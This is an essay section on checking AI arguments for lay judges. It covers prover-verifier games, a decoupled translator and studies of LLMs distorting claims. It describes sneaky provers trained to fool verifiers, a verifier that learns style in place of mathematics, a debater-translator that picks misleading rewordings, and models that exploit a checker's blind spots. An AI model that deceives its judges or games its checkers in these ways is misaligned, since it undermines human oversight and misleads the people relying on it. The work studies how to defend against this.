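Nobody has to follow those pages to know that the proof is valid, but somebody still has to understand the statement it proves. Some statements are easy, such as "no fraction multiplied by itself gives 2". Others use familiar symbols as jargon, with a special meaning, like "unique" in the functor debate. In Lean, subtraction between natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will accept a proof that one such number minus another is always at least zero, and a reader who assumes the minus sign has its usual meaning will think that Lean has proved something false.

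The prose version of a proof needs to be checked separately from the Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the meaning and still produce code that Lean accepts. One of their examples is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so Lean's check does not establish that the written proof is correct.

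Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, says that Lean code written by AI is strong evidence only after people have run certain tests on it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code, and the post reports that nobody had yet run these tests systematically.

Mathematicians disagree about how much a proof is worth if people can't read it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean but considers this basically an appeal to authority. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight. Their objection matters less to a lay judge who only needs a verdict, since she couldn't have followed an ordinary proof of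 the Riemann hypothesis either.

But she can't use Lean for most of the questions she faces. It could confirm that if the people who stopped taking the blood-pressure drug were just like the others, then the 6-point fall shows what the drug does, but it couldn't establish whether they were. For arguments about the world, she needs a model that writes in a way she can check herself.

### The prover–verifier game

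Developers can try to train a model to write like this. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this with models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age.

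In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and later its solutions were largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from a less heavily trained model.

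To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues added a weaker model, the verifier, which reads a solution and scores how likely it is to be right. The stronger model is the prover. Ideally, the pair would have two properties. Write x for a problem, π(x) for the prover's solution and v for the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. Completeness means that the prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solution:

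$$\text{correct}(x, \pi(x)) = v(x, \pi(x)) = 1 \quad \text{for every } x$$

Soundness means that no other prover π′ of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted:

$$\text{correct}(x, \pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } \pi'$$

A verifier should be sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong answer, and it should also accept every right one. Rejecting everything achieves only the first goal and makes the verifier useless, while accepting everything achieves only the second and lets anyone fool it. Real models achieve neither perfectly, so the researchers looked for improvement in both.

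In each round of training, the researchers first train a fresh verifier on right and wrong solutions to the same problems, using the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section so that right solutions score higher. They then train the prover, telling it each time to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should convince the verifier with a right solution, and a sneaky one should do so with a wrong solution. The next verifier trains partly on the sneaky solutions, so old tricks stop working.

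The sneaky solutions to the problem about Shawna show the change. The correct answer, her father's age, is 45. In the first round, the prover correctly calculates that Shawna is 9 but then gives 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, its arithmetic is right, but it multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which gives 15 for Shawna's age and 75 for her father's.

The prover's reward depends on V′, the amount by which the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

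$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

For four invented solutions, the rewards would be:

| Solution | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, very convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
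| Wrong, very unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The researchers deliberately penalised the helpful prover less for a fairly convincing wrong solution than for an unconvincing right one. Training went worse when they tried a reward that put the prover's assigned role ahead of being convincing. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers had quickly settled into different styles. A verifier can then score well by recognising the style without learning any mathematics, much like a judge who votes against whoever uses jargon.

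### What happened with human readers

The weak verifier is meant to stand in for a person, so Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people benefited too. They showed solutions to 75 paid raters, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. The raters saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training and received no feedback on their answers. After dropping four people whose results looked like guessing, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

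As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged them about as well as they judged solutions from the original model, which solved far fewer problems. This is good evidence that text written for a weak model can also suit people with little time.

The evidence that people found sneaky solutions harder to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The same pilot tested provers with no assigned role that were rewarded only for convincing the verifier. This setup is closer to ordinary training on ratings. The verifiers became harder to fool, but people did not judge the solutions more accurately.

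The choice of verifier also matters. Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers hadn't tuned every setting, so these limits may not be firm, but they suggest that to be useful, an AI judge has to be weaker than the prover, though not by too much.

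The raters knew the vocabulary, since the problems were about ages, exams and pots of paint. They were weak judges because they had only 45 seconds. A lay reader of the blood-pressure argument might not know what "ignorable" means, even with unlimited time. A small verifier trained on technical text might know the word, in which case training against it would not teach the prover to explain it.

### The legibility tax

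The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to give checkable answers. In this experiment, the model trained only for correctness solved about 80% of the problems, and the helpful prover solved about 60%. According to OpenAI, this means the game kept about half of the improvement that training for correctness alone produced.

Losing 20 points of accuracy would discourage most developers from using the method, but Kirchner and colleagues think their figure may be too pessimistic because their prover had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text. They suggested training one model to find the answer and another to turn its working into something readable. This would also avoid putting training pressure on the first model's reasoning, which they worry could teach the model to hide its intentions.

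### A separate translator

Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver to get right answers and then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites the solver's working for the verifier. The translator can also play a sneaky role, in which it argues for a wrong answer and is given the right one so that it can avoid it.

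They also changed the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues required the prover to be right every time. Kim and Lee ask only that the verifier accept the solution whenever it is right:

$$\text{correct}(x, \pi(x)) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x, \pi(x)) = 1$$

Soundness still means that the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer. A model can then be checkable without always being right, which is a more natural use of "checkable". An honest specialist who is sometimes wrong can still write so that others catch the mistakes.

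The reward is similar to the earlier one. For each piece of working, the translator writes four versions, and v′ is the verifier's score for a version after the researchers rescale the four scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let c be 1 if the solver's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the translator fails its role, or } v' \le 0 \\ v' & \text{if it is sneaky and } v' > 0 \\ (2c - 1)\,v' & \text{if it is faithful and } v' > 0 \end{cases}$$

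A faithful translator fails its role if it changes the solver's answer, and a sneaky one fails if it gives the right answer. The factor 2c − 1 equals 1 when the solver is right and −1 when it is wrong, so a faithful translator loses points for making a wrong answer very convincing. But with only four versions to compare, v′ cannot exceed about 1.7. The translator therefore loses less for even the most convincing version of a wrong answer than the 2 points it loses for a below-average version, so it still has some reason to present wrong answers well.

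Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI had. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the verifier had 1.5 billion. They tested everything on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with translator | 56.9% |
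| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator's accuracy was lower than the solver's by about one question in 1,024, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. The design nearly guarantees this, because the translator is given the solver's answer and only has to repeat it, which it did 99.8% of the time.

The ordinary game's score of 22.3% probably exaggerates the advantage. The solver could think at length before the translator wrote anything, but the prover in the ordinary game could not, which Kim and Lee say could have been another main cause of its low score. They also had to change several details of the original method, and the 22.3% is far below the 60% that OpenAI's larger models achieved.

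More importantly, nobody tested the translations on people. The evidence that they became easier to read is the researchers' impression that they got shorter and more structured, and one set of samples. The samples come from a problem that asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver wrote that 3 × 42 = 126 and that 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator's version gave 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, and then "Answer: 168".

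Kim and Lee say that this version gets straight to the point. But it omits the addition that connects the working to the answer. The sneaky translator's version from the same round contains almost the same two steps and ends with 126. A reader who compared the two versions would have to notice for herself that the question asks for a total. Most people can add 42 and 126, so the omission does little harm here, but the same kind of compression makes expert prose hard for outsiders to check.

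Both methods also need an answer key. Without one, researchers can't label correct solutions for the verifier or check whether the sneaky model's solutions are wrong, as intended. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that verifiers might rely on whether a model's answers agree with one another or on how convincing they are, but training a model to convince a verifier gave human readers no clear benefit in the pilot. They also hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would keep its clear style in subjects without them. Neither experiment tested this, since both used only school mathematics.

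Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the solver's answer, even if it changes the reasoning. Suppose a solver concludes that the blood-pressure drug works, assuming that the people who stopped taking it were no different from the rest. A translator could replace that assumption with the false but reassuring claim that hardly anyone stopped, and the translation would still count as perfectly faithful as long as it concluded that the drug works.

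## Translating expert arguments without changing what they say

A translation can keep an expert's conclusion and still change the argument for it. A faithful translation rewords an argument for lay readers but keeps its claims, their strength, their conditions and the steps between them. For the blood-pressure argument, a careful translation might be:

> The trial found no clear effect on blood pressure among everyone assigned the drug. Among those who kept taking it, blood pressure fell by 6 points. Once we allow for the differences we measured, whether people stopped taking the drug was unrelated to how their blood pressure would have turned out. The 6-point fall therefore shows the drug's effect.

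Each of these mistranslations fails one test:

| Test | What has to stay the same | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | What the argument asserts | "Hardly anyone stopped taking the drug." |
| Strength | How firmly it asserts it | "The drug had no effect among everyone assigned it." |
| Conditions | When, or for whom, it holds | "Whether people stopped had nothing to do with how their blood pressure would have turned out." |
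| Steps | Which claims support which | "The 6-point fall shows what the drug does. Separately, once we allow for the differences we measured, whether people stopped had nothing to do with how their blood pressure would have turned out." |

Saying that the drug "had no effect" rules out the modest effect that "null" allows. Leaving out the measured differences invites an objection that the specialist has already answered, for example that the people who carried on were younger. The mistranslation in the last row keeps every claim but doesn't show that the conclusion depends on the claim about stopping, so the judge doesn't know to question that claim.

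The shorter plain version in earlier sections fails these tests on strength ("did not fall") and on conditions ("no different"). It still helps the judge find the doubtful premise, but it is unfair to the specialist, who never claimed the two groups were the same.

A faithful translation of a specialist's argument should keep any mistakes in it. If the translator quietly corrects one, the judge may approve an argument that the specialist never made.

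### How models change what a text says

Most research on AI simplification uses news, encyclopedia articles or medical findings, not arguments. In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers compare original sentences with simpler versions and look for inserted, deleted and substituted information. In news stories that professional editors had rewritten at the simplest of several levels, 43% of the sentences had lost their main idea. That figure overstates the problem, because the editors sometimes moved information to a neighbouring sentence.

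Substitutions were less common in human-written simplifications than in many models' output. In one set of encyclopedia sentences, they affected about 8% of the human versions and 27% of those by a model called Access. In a medical example, a model made the opposite mistake to the one with "null". The original said there was no difference in operating time, but the model wrote that there was not enough evidence to tell.

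Leaving out a few words can also remove a condition. One original sentence let people add text to the covers of a modified version of a document. The simplified sentence left out "in the Modified Version", so it seemed to allow changes to the unmodified document as well.

Those models were far weaker than today's, but later ones also tend to broaden claims. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and looked for ones that dropped a quantity or a named group of people, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that a drug did better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning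 the 26 weeks or the placebo.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with Llama 3.3. They also compared several models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

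Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds of the wording changes the researchers were counting, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Some of these changes are probably harmless, however. If the trial was good, little is lost when "coffee did not cause more extra heartbeats" becomes "coffee does not cause more extra heartbeats".

Lay readers may understand an expert's exact words differently than the expert does. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people statements such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", which don't say how many people they apply to. Laypeople rated such statements as more credible and more broadly applicable than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings. A translator may therefore have to add "among the people in this trial"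 to preserve a claim's original strength, and an AI checker may judge the addition unnecessary.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested the strength of claims directly. They had models rewrite single sentences and then had another model decide whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. The largest models they tested often changed the certainty:

| Model | Science rewritten as news: changed | Of all rewrites, more certain | Medical findings paraphrased: changed | Of all paraphrases, more certain |
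|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

Most of the models in the study raised certainty more often than they lowered it, though GPT-5.4 lowered it more often when writing news. By the same measure, journalists, who also follow the conventions of news writing, had changed the certainty of only 24% of the findings, but the comparison is loose because they may have had more context. The task closest to translating for a lay judge was rewriting medical findings for patients. The five smaller models tested on it changed the certainty of 12.5% to 27% of sentences.

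Instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve certainty reduced the share of altered news sentences from 64% to 42% across the smaller models. With these instructions, increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced, which removes the bias on average but doesn't help a judge reading a single argument.

These figures depend on an AI model's ratings of which sentence sounds more certain. Belem and colleagues compared the model with 129 people and found that it matched their average view better than a typical individual did. But people agreed with one another only weakly, so some of the changes may be too subtle to matter. The figures also predate newer models, which may do better.

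Changes can build up if a text passes through several models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This is a reason to translate directly from the expert's text rather than from a summary.

Models also add claims that the source doesn't support. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) asked three models to summarise clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, using only the trial record. On a scale where 3 means fully faithful, the summaries averaged 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims and 2.73 for reporting statistics correctly. The evidence is weak because there were only 51 summaries and one person scored them all, but it suggests that telling a model to add nothing isn't enough to stop it.

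### Whether readers understand more

Simplification could still be worthwhile if it helps readers understand much more. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google (2025) tested a simplifier designed to lose as little information as possible. Their 4,563 participants had no background in the subjects they read about. Some read original excerpts and others read simplified ones, then all answered five-option multiple-choice questions that the researchers had written without seeing the simplified versions.

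Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for medical research papers and smaller for law and finance. Readers' confidence also rose by 0.24 points on a scale from −2 to 2, but the researchers warn that confidence is a poor guide to comprehension. This fits the evidence on the easiness effect.

A comprehension test can also miss an unfaithful translation. The largest gain on any question, 38 points, was for an excerpt about a lung disease. The original calls the disease "increasingly recognized", and the simplified version says it is "becoming more common". Doctors can recognise a disease more often without more people having it, so the claim has changed. The question asked what happens to patients' lungs, so a reader could answer it correctly and still believe the disease was becoming more common.

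Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, compared GPT-4's lay summaries of papers in the journal *PNAS* with those the scientists had written themselves. In one experiment, 250 people each read summaries of five papers, with the version of each chosen at random. People who read GPT-4's version explained the research more accurately in their own words. They also did slightly better on a multiple-choice question, but that difference could be due to chance.

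GPT-4 itself and a related model, GPT-4o, graded the explanations, and no expert checked GPT-4's summaries against the papers. The experiment therefore shows that people could restate the summaries better, but not that they understood the research better. Markowitz also picked the pairs that differed most in their use of common words, so the benefit may be smaller for a typical paper.

The wording also affected readers' opinions of the scientists. In both of Markowitz's experiments on these opinions, readers rated the scientists as slightly less intelligent after reading GPT-4's version. In one experiment they also rated the scientists as more trustworthy, but that result was unclear in the other, which used more papers. A translation can therefore make an expert seem less capable, which could count against her if the judge treats apparent expertise as evidence.

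*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which readers rated AI-written and human-written medical summaries similarly but understood the human-written ones better. In *ReLay*'s own study, 50 laypeople read expert-written summaries and later read personalised ones by GPT-5.2, after asking a chatbot questions about the research. They understood the personalised summaries better, but the chat may have helped as much as the wording did, and everyone read the expert-written summaries first.

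These readers' ratings of a summary were almost unrelated to how well they understood it. If this is generally true, asking a lay judge whether a translation was clear is a poor way to find out whether it worked.

### Ways to check a translation

One automatic check is to generate questions from the translation, answer them from the original, and compare those answers with the translation's. This catches a mistake only if some question covers the part that changed. If a translator changed a fall in blood pressure from 6 points to 10, the question "How far did it fall?" would expose the mistake. But that question would not reveal whether the translator had also changed the assumption about people who stopped.

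*InfoLossQA* (2024) describes generating questions that the simplified text leaves unanswered or answers only vaguely, along with answers from the original. If a translation left out the assumption, the judge might see the question "What did the researchers assume about people who stopped taking the drug?" She would then know what is missing without having to read the original.

Another kind of check tests whether the original and the translation entail each other, meaning that each follows from the other. Checking only that the translation follows from the original would let a weaker claim through, because "the drug lowers blood pressure in some people" follows from "the drug lowers blood pressure in everyone". Checking one sentence at a time can also miss a broken argument. The mistranslation that separates the assumption from the conclusion would pass, because each of its sentences follows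 from the original.

Explanations that a translator adds are difficult for both methods. For *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), annotators with biomedical training labelled 200 human-written lay summaries. About 44% of the sentences added material such as a definition or background, and 66% of those could not be checked against the scientific abstract. A strict check against the abstract would reject good definitions along with bad ones, so *PlainQAFact* checks added explanations against medical reference works instead.

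Current models may be weakest at adding explanations. Chan and colleagues scored GPT-5.2's summaries without personalisation at 0.976 out of 1 for faithfulness to the source, but only 0.642 for added explanations. They compared each explanation with five short passages from medical research, so some of the failures may be true statements that those passages didn't cover. Asking GPT-5.2 to tailor its summaries to a reader lowered the explanation score to between 0.49 and 0.54.

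Back-translation is another way to check a plain version. A second system, which hasn't seen the original, turns the plain text back into expert language, and someone compares the result with what the expert wrote. The studies above used other checks, so it's unclear how well this would work for expert arguments. The second system could hide a mistranslation by restoring the expert's wording. For example, it might turn "those who stopped were no different" into "non-adherence ignorable" because statisticians usually put it that way. The result would match the original even though the plain version makes a stronger claim.

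An expert who compares the translation with the original can in principle catch every kind of failure. Auditors for *PERCS* (2025), a dataset of medical summaries, were instructed to look for wrong definitions, synonyms that change the medical meaning and misleading background. In *FactPICO* (2024), experts tended to rate simpler AI summaries as less factual.

Expert audits are slow and expensive, and the curse of knowledge affects auditors too. A statistician who reads "no different" may supply the missing condition without noticing. She may also misjudge how broadly a lay reader will interpret a sentence. One remedy would be for a lay reader to restate the translation in her own words and for the expert to check the restatement.

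### What to reward

Developers need a reward to train a model to translate faithfully, and the obvious one is lay readers' approval. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers preferred the AI simplification for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. Experts then edited the AI versions to preserve the scientific meaning.

Lay readers are more likely to approve of a translation that oversimplifies. Leaving out a condition makes the text shorter and makes it sound more confident, and a reader who sees only the translation can't tell that the condition is missing. A reader who sees both texts may not understand the original. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may overgeneralise partly because raters like confident, broadly applicable answers.

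Suppose 70% of readers prefer a translation that drops a condition. In the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section, this corresponds to a score gap of

$$\ln\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right) \approx 0.85$$

Training will favour the unfaithful version unless another part of the reward subtracts more than 0.85 for dropping the condition. Developers therefore need to score readability and fidelity separately. Lay readers could answer questions about the translation, which measures comprehension better than asking their opinions. A checker with both texts could apply the four tests, ignoring style.

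How developers combine the scores matters as well. Google's system rated readability from 1 to 10 and gave each error a weight, such as 2 for a missing claim and 4 for a factual distortion. It then calculated

$$\text{score} = \text{average readability} - \frac{\text{average weighted errors}}{10}$$

Under this formula, each missing claim lowers the score by 0.2, so one extra point of readability outweighs four missing claims. Google used the score only to improve the instructions it gave its simplifier, and a person picked the final version from the best candidates. A model trained directly on such a score could learn to omit claims to make the text more readable.

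*RLDE* (2026), a method for training a model to edit documents, acknowledges that a model can raise its readability score by deleting text. Its reward therefore includes penalties for shortening the text and for changing its meaning. The meaning penalty is

$$\max(0,\ \tau - \text{similarity between the old and new versions})$$

where τ is a threshold. The similarity score comes from a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Devaraj and colleagues tested the same kind of score on simplified sentences. Its correlation with the severity of deletions was −0.72, so it detected them fairly well, but for substitutions the figure was only −0.18. Changing "no different" to "different" might cost the model nothing. The penalty also compares each version with the one just before it, so small changes could accumulate over many edits.

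Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, use a better measure of meaning. They trained a small model to simplify text for language learners, with separate rewards for suitable vocabulary, preserved meaning and natural prose. The meaning reward is 1 if the original sentence and its simplified version each follow from the other, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The trained model used more words at the learner's level than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 while keeping the original meaning. However, the model simplified encyclopedia and news articles, and a weakened claim could still earn half the meaning reward.

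A stricter reward would count readability only if the translation passed all four tests. Let f be the lowest of its four fidelity scores and τ the pass mark:

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{readability} & \text{if } f \ge \tau \\ -1 & \text{if } f < \tau \end{cases}$$

with readability never below 0. Clear writing could not then make up for a missing assumption. This design is untested, and it would only work with a reliable checker, because the model would learn to exploit whatever the checker missed.

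Developers could train the checker without knowing whether the experts' arguments were correct. They could take faithful translations and alter each one so that it fails one test. You and Guo did something similar to test their method when they had GPT-4o turn correct sentences into incorrect ones. The sneaky translator from the decoupled prover–verifier game could also supply examples if it were trained to produce unfaithful translations instead of wrong answers. Belem and colleagues propose training that penalises shifts in certainty, but they haven't tried it.

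### When the translator wants to win

A debater who translates its own argument has a reason to mislead the judge and plenty of opportunity, because hardly any rewording matches the original exactly. Alpert (2026) argues in *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text*, a company policy on writing with AI, that every rewrite changes the meaning. A neutral translator's mistakes may help either side, but a debater can choose changes that help its own.

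Automatic checks are less reliable against such a translator. Suppose a checker catches 90% of unfaithful translations. If the translator can privately try 20 of them, and the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

One solution is to use a translator that gains nothing from the verdict. Yuntian Deng built one for Claudish, although the University of Waterloo interview about it does not mention any test of its accuracy.

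Even a neutral translator can affect the outcome. If an honest debater writes "may" and a dishonest one writes "does", a translator that tends to strengthen claims will make the two debaters sound alike, and the judge will lose a useful clue. A translator built from the same model as the debaters may also miss the same errors they do. None of the simplification studies tested a neutral translator in a debate.

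Another solution is to let each debater translate its own argument and its rival contest any phrase. The debater will avoid wording that unfairly hurts its case, and the rival has an incentive to expose wording that unfairly helps it. If a debater translated "non-adherence ignorable" as "too few people stopped to matter", the rival could object that the original term isn't about how many people stopped.

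If the judge doesn't know whom to believe, she could ask the author whether the argument would still work if half as many people had stopped. If so, the argument can't depend on how many people stopped, and the translation has to change. If not, the rival can use the actual number against the argument.

A rival might also object to everything to confuse the judge, so objections would need a limit or a penalty. This arrangement seems untested too, and it might not work, since pointing out a phrase's double meaning didn't reliably help judges in the early debates about icebergs.

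The easiest option is to show the judge a plain-language version with a link to the original. Google's experiment tested part of this idea by showing some people the original and simplified texts together, but its questions measured comprehension, not whether anyone noticed a mistranslation. Many judges won't open the link, just as many readers ignored optional definitions, and those who do may not understand the original.

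The link would be more useful to an expert auditor. Suppose an auditor checks one translation in 20 and always recognises a dishonest one. A translator would then expect to lose by cheating if the penalty were more than 20 times the gain. A less reliable auditor would need a larger penalty or more frequent checks.

For debates, it is probably best to let rivals contest translations and to keep the originals for audits. Someone who understands the original then reads every translation and has a reason to object. A lone consultant has no rival, so a neutral translator with regular expert audits would be safer.
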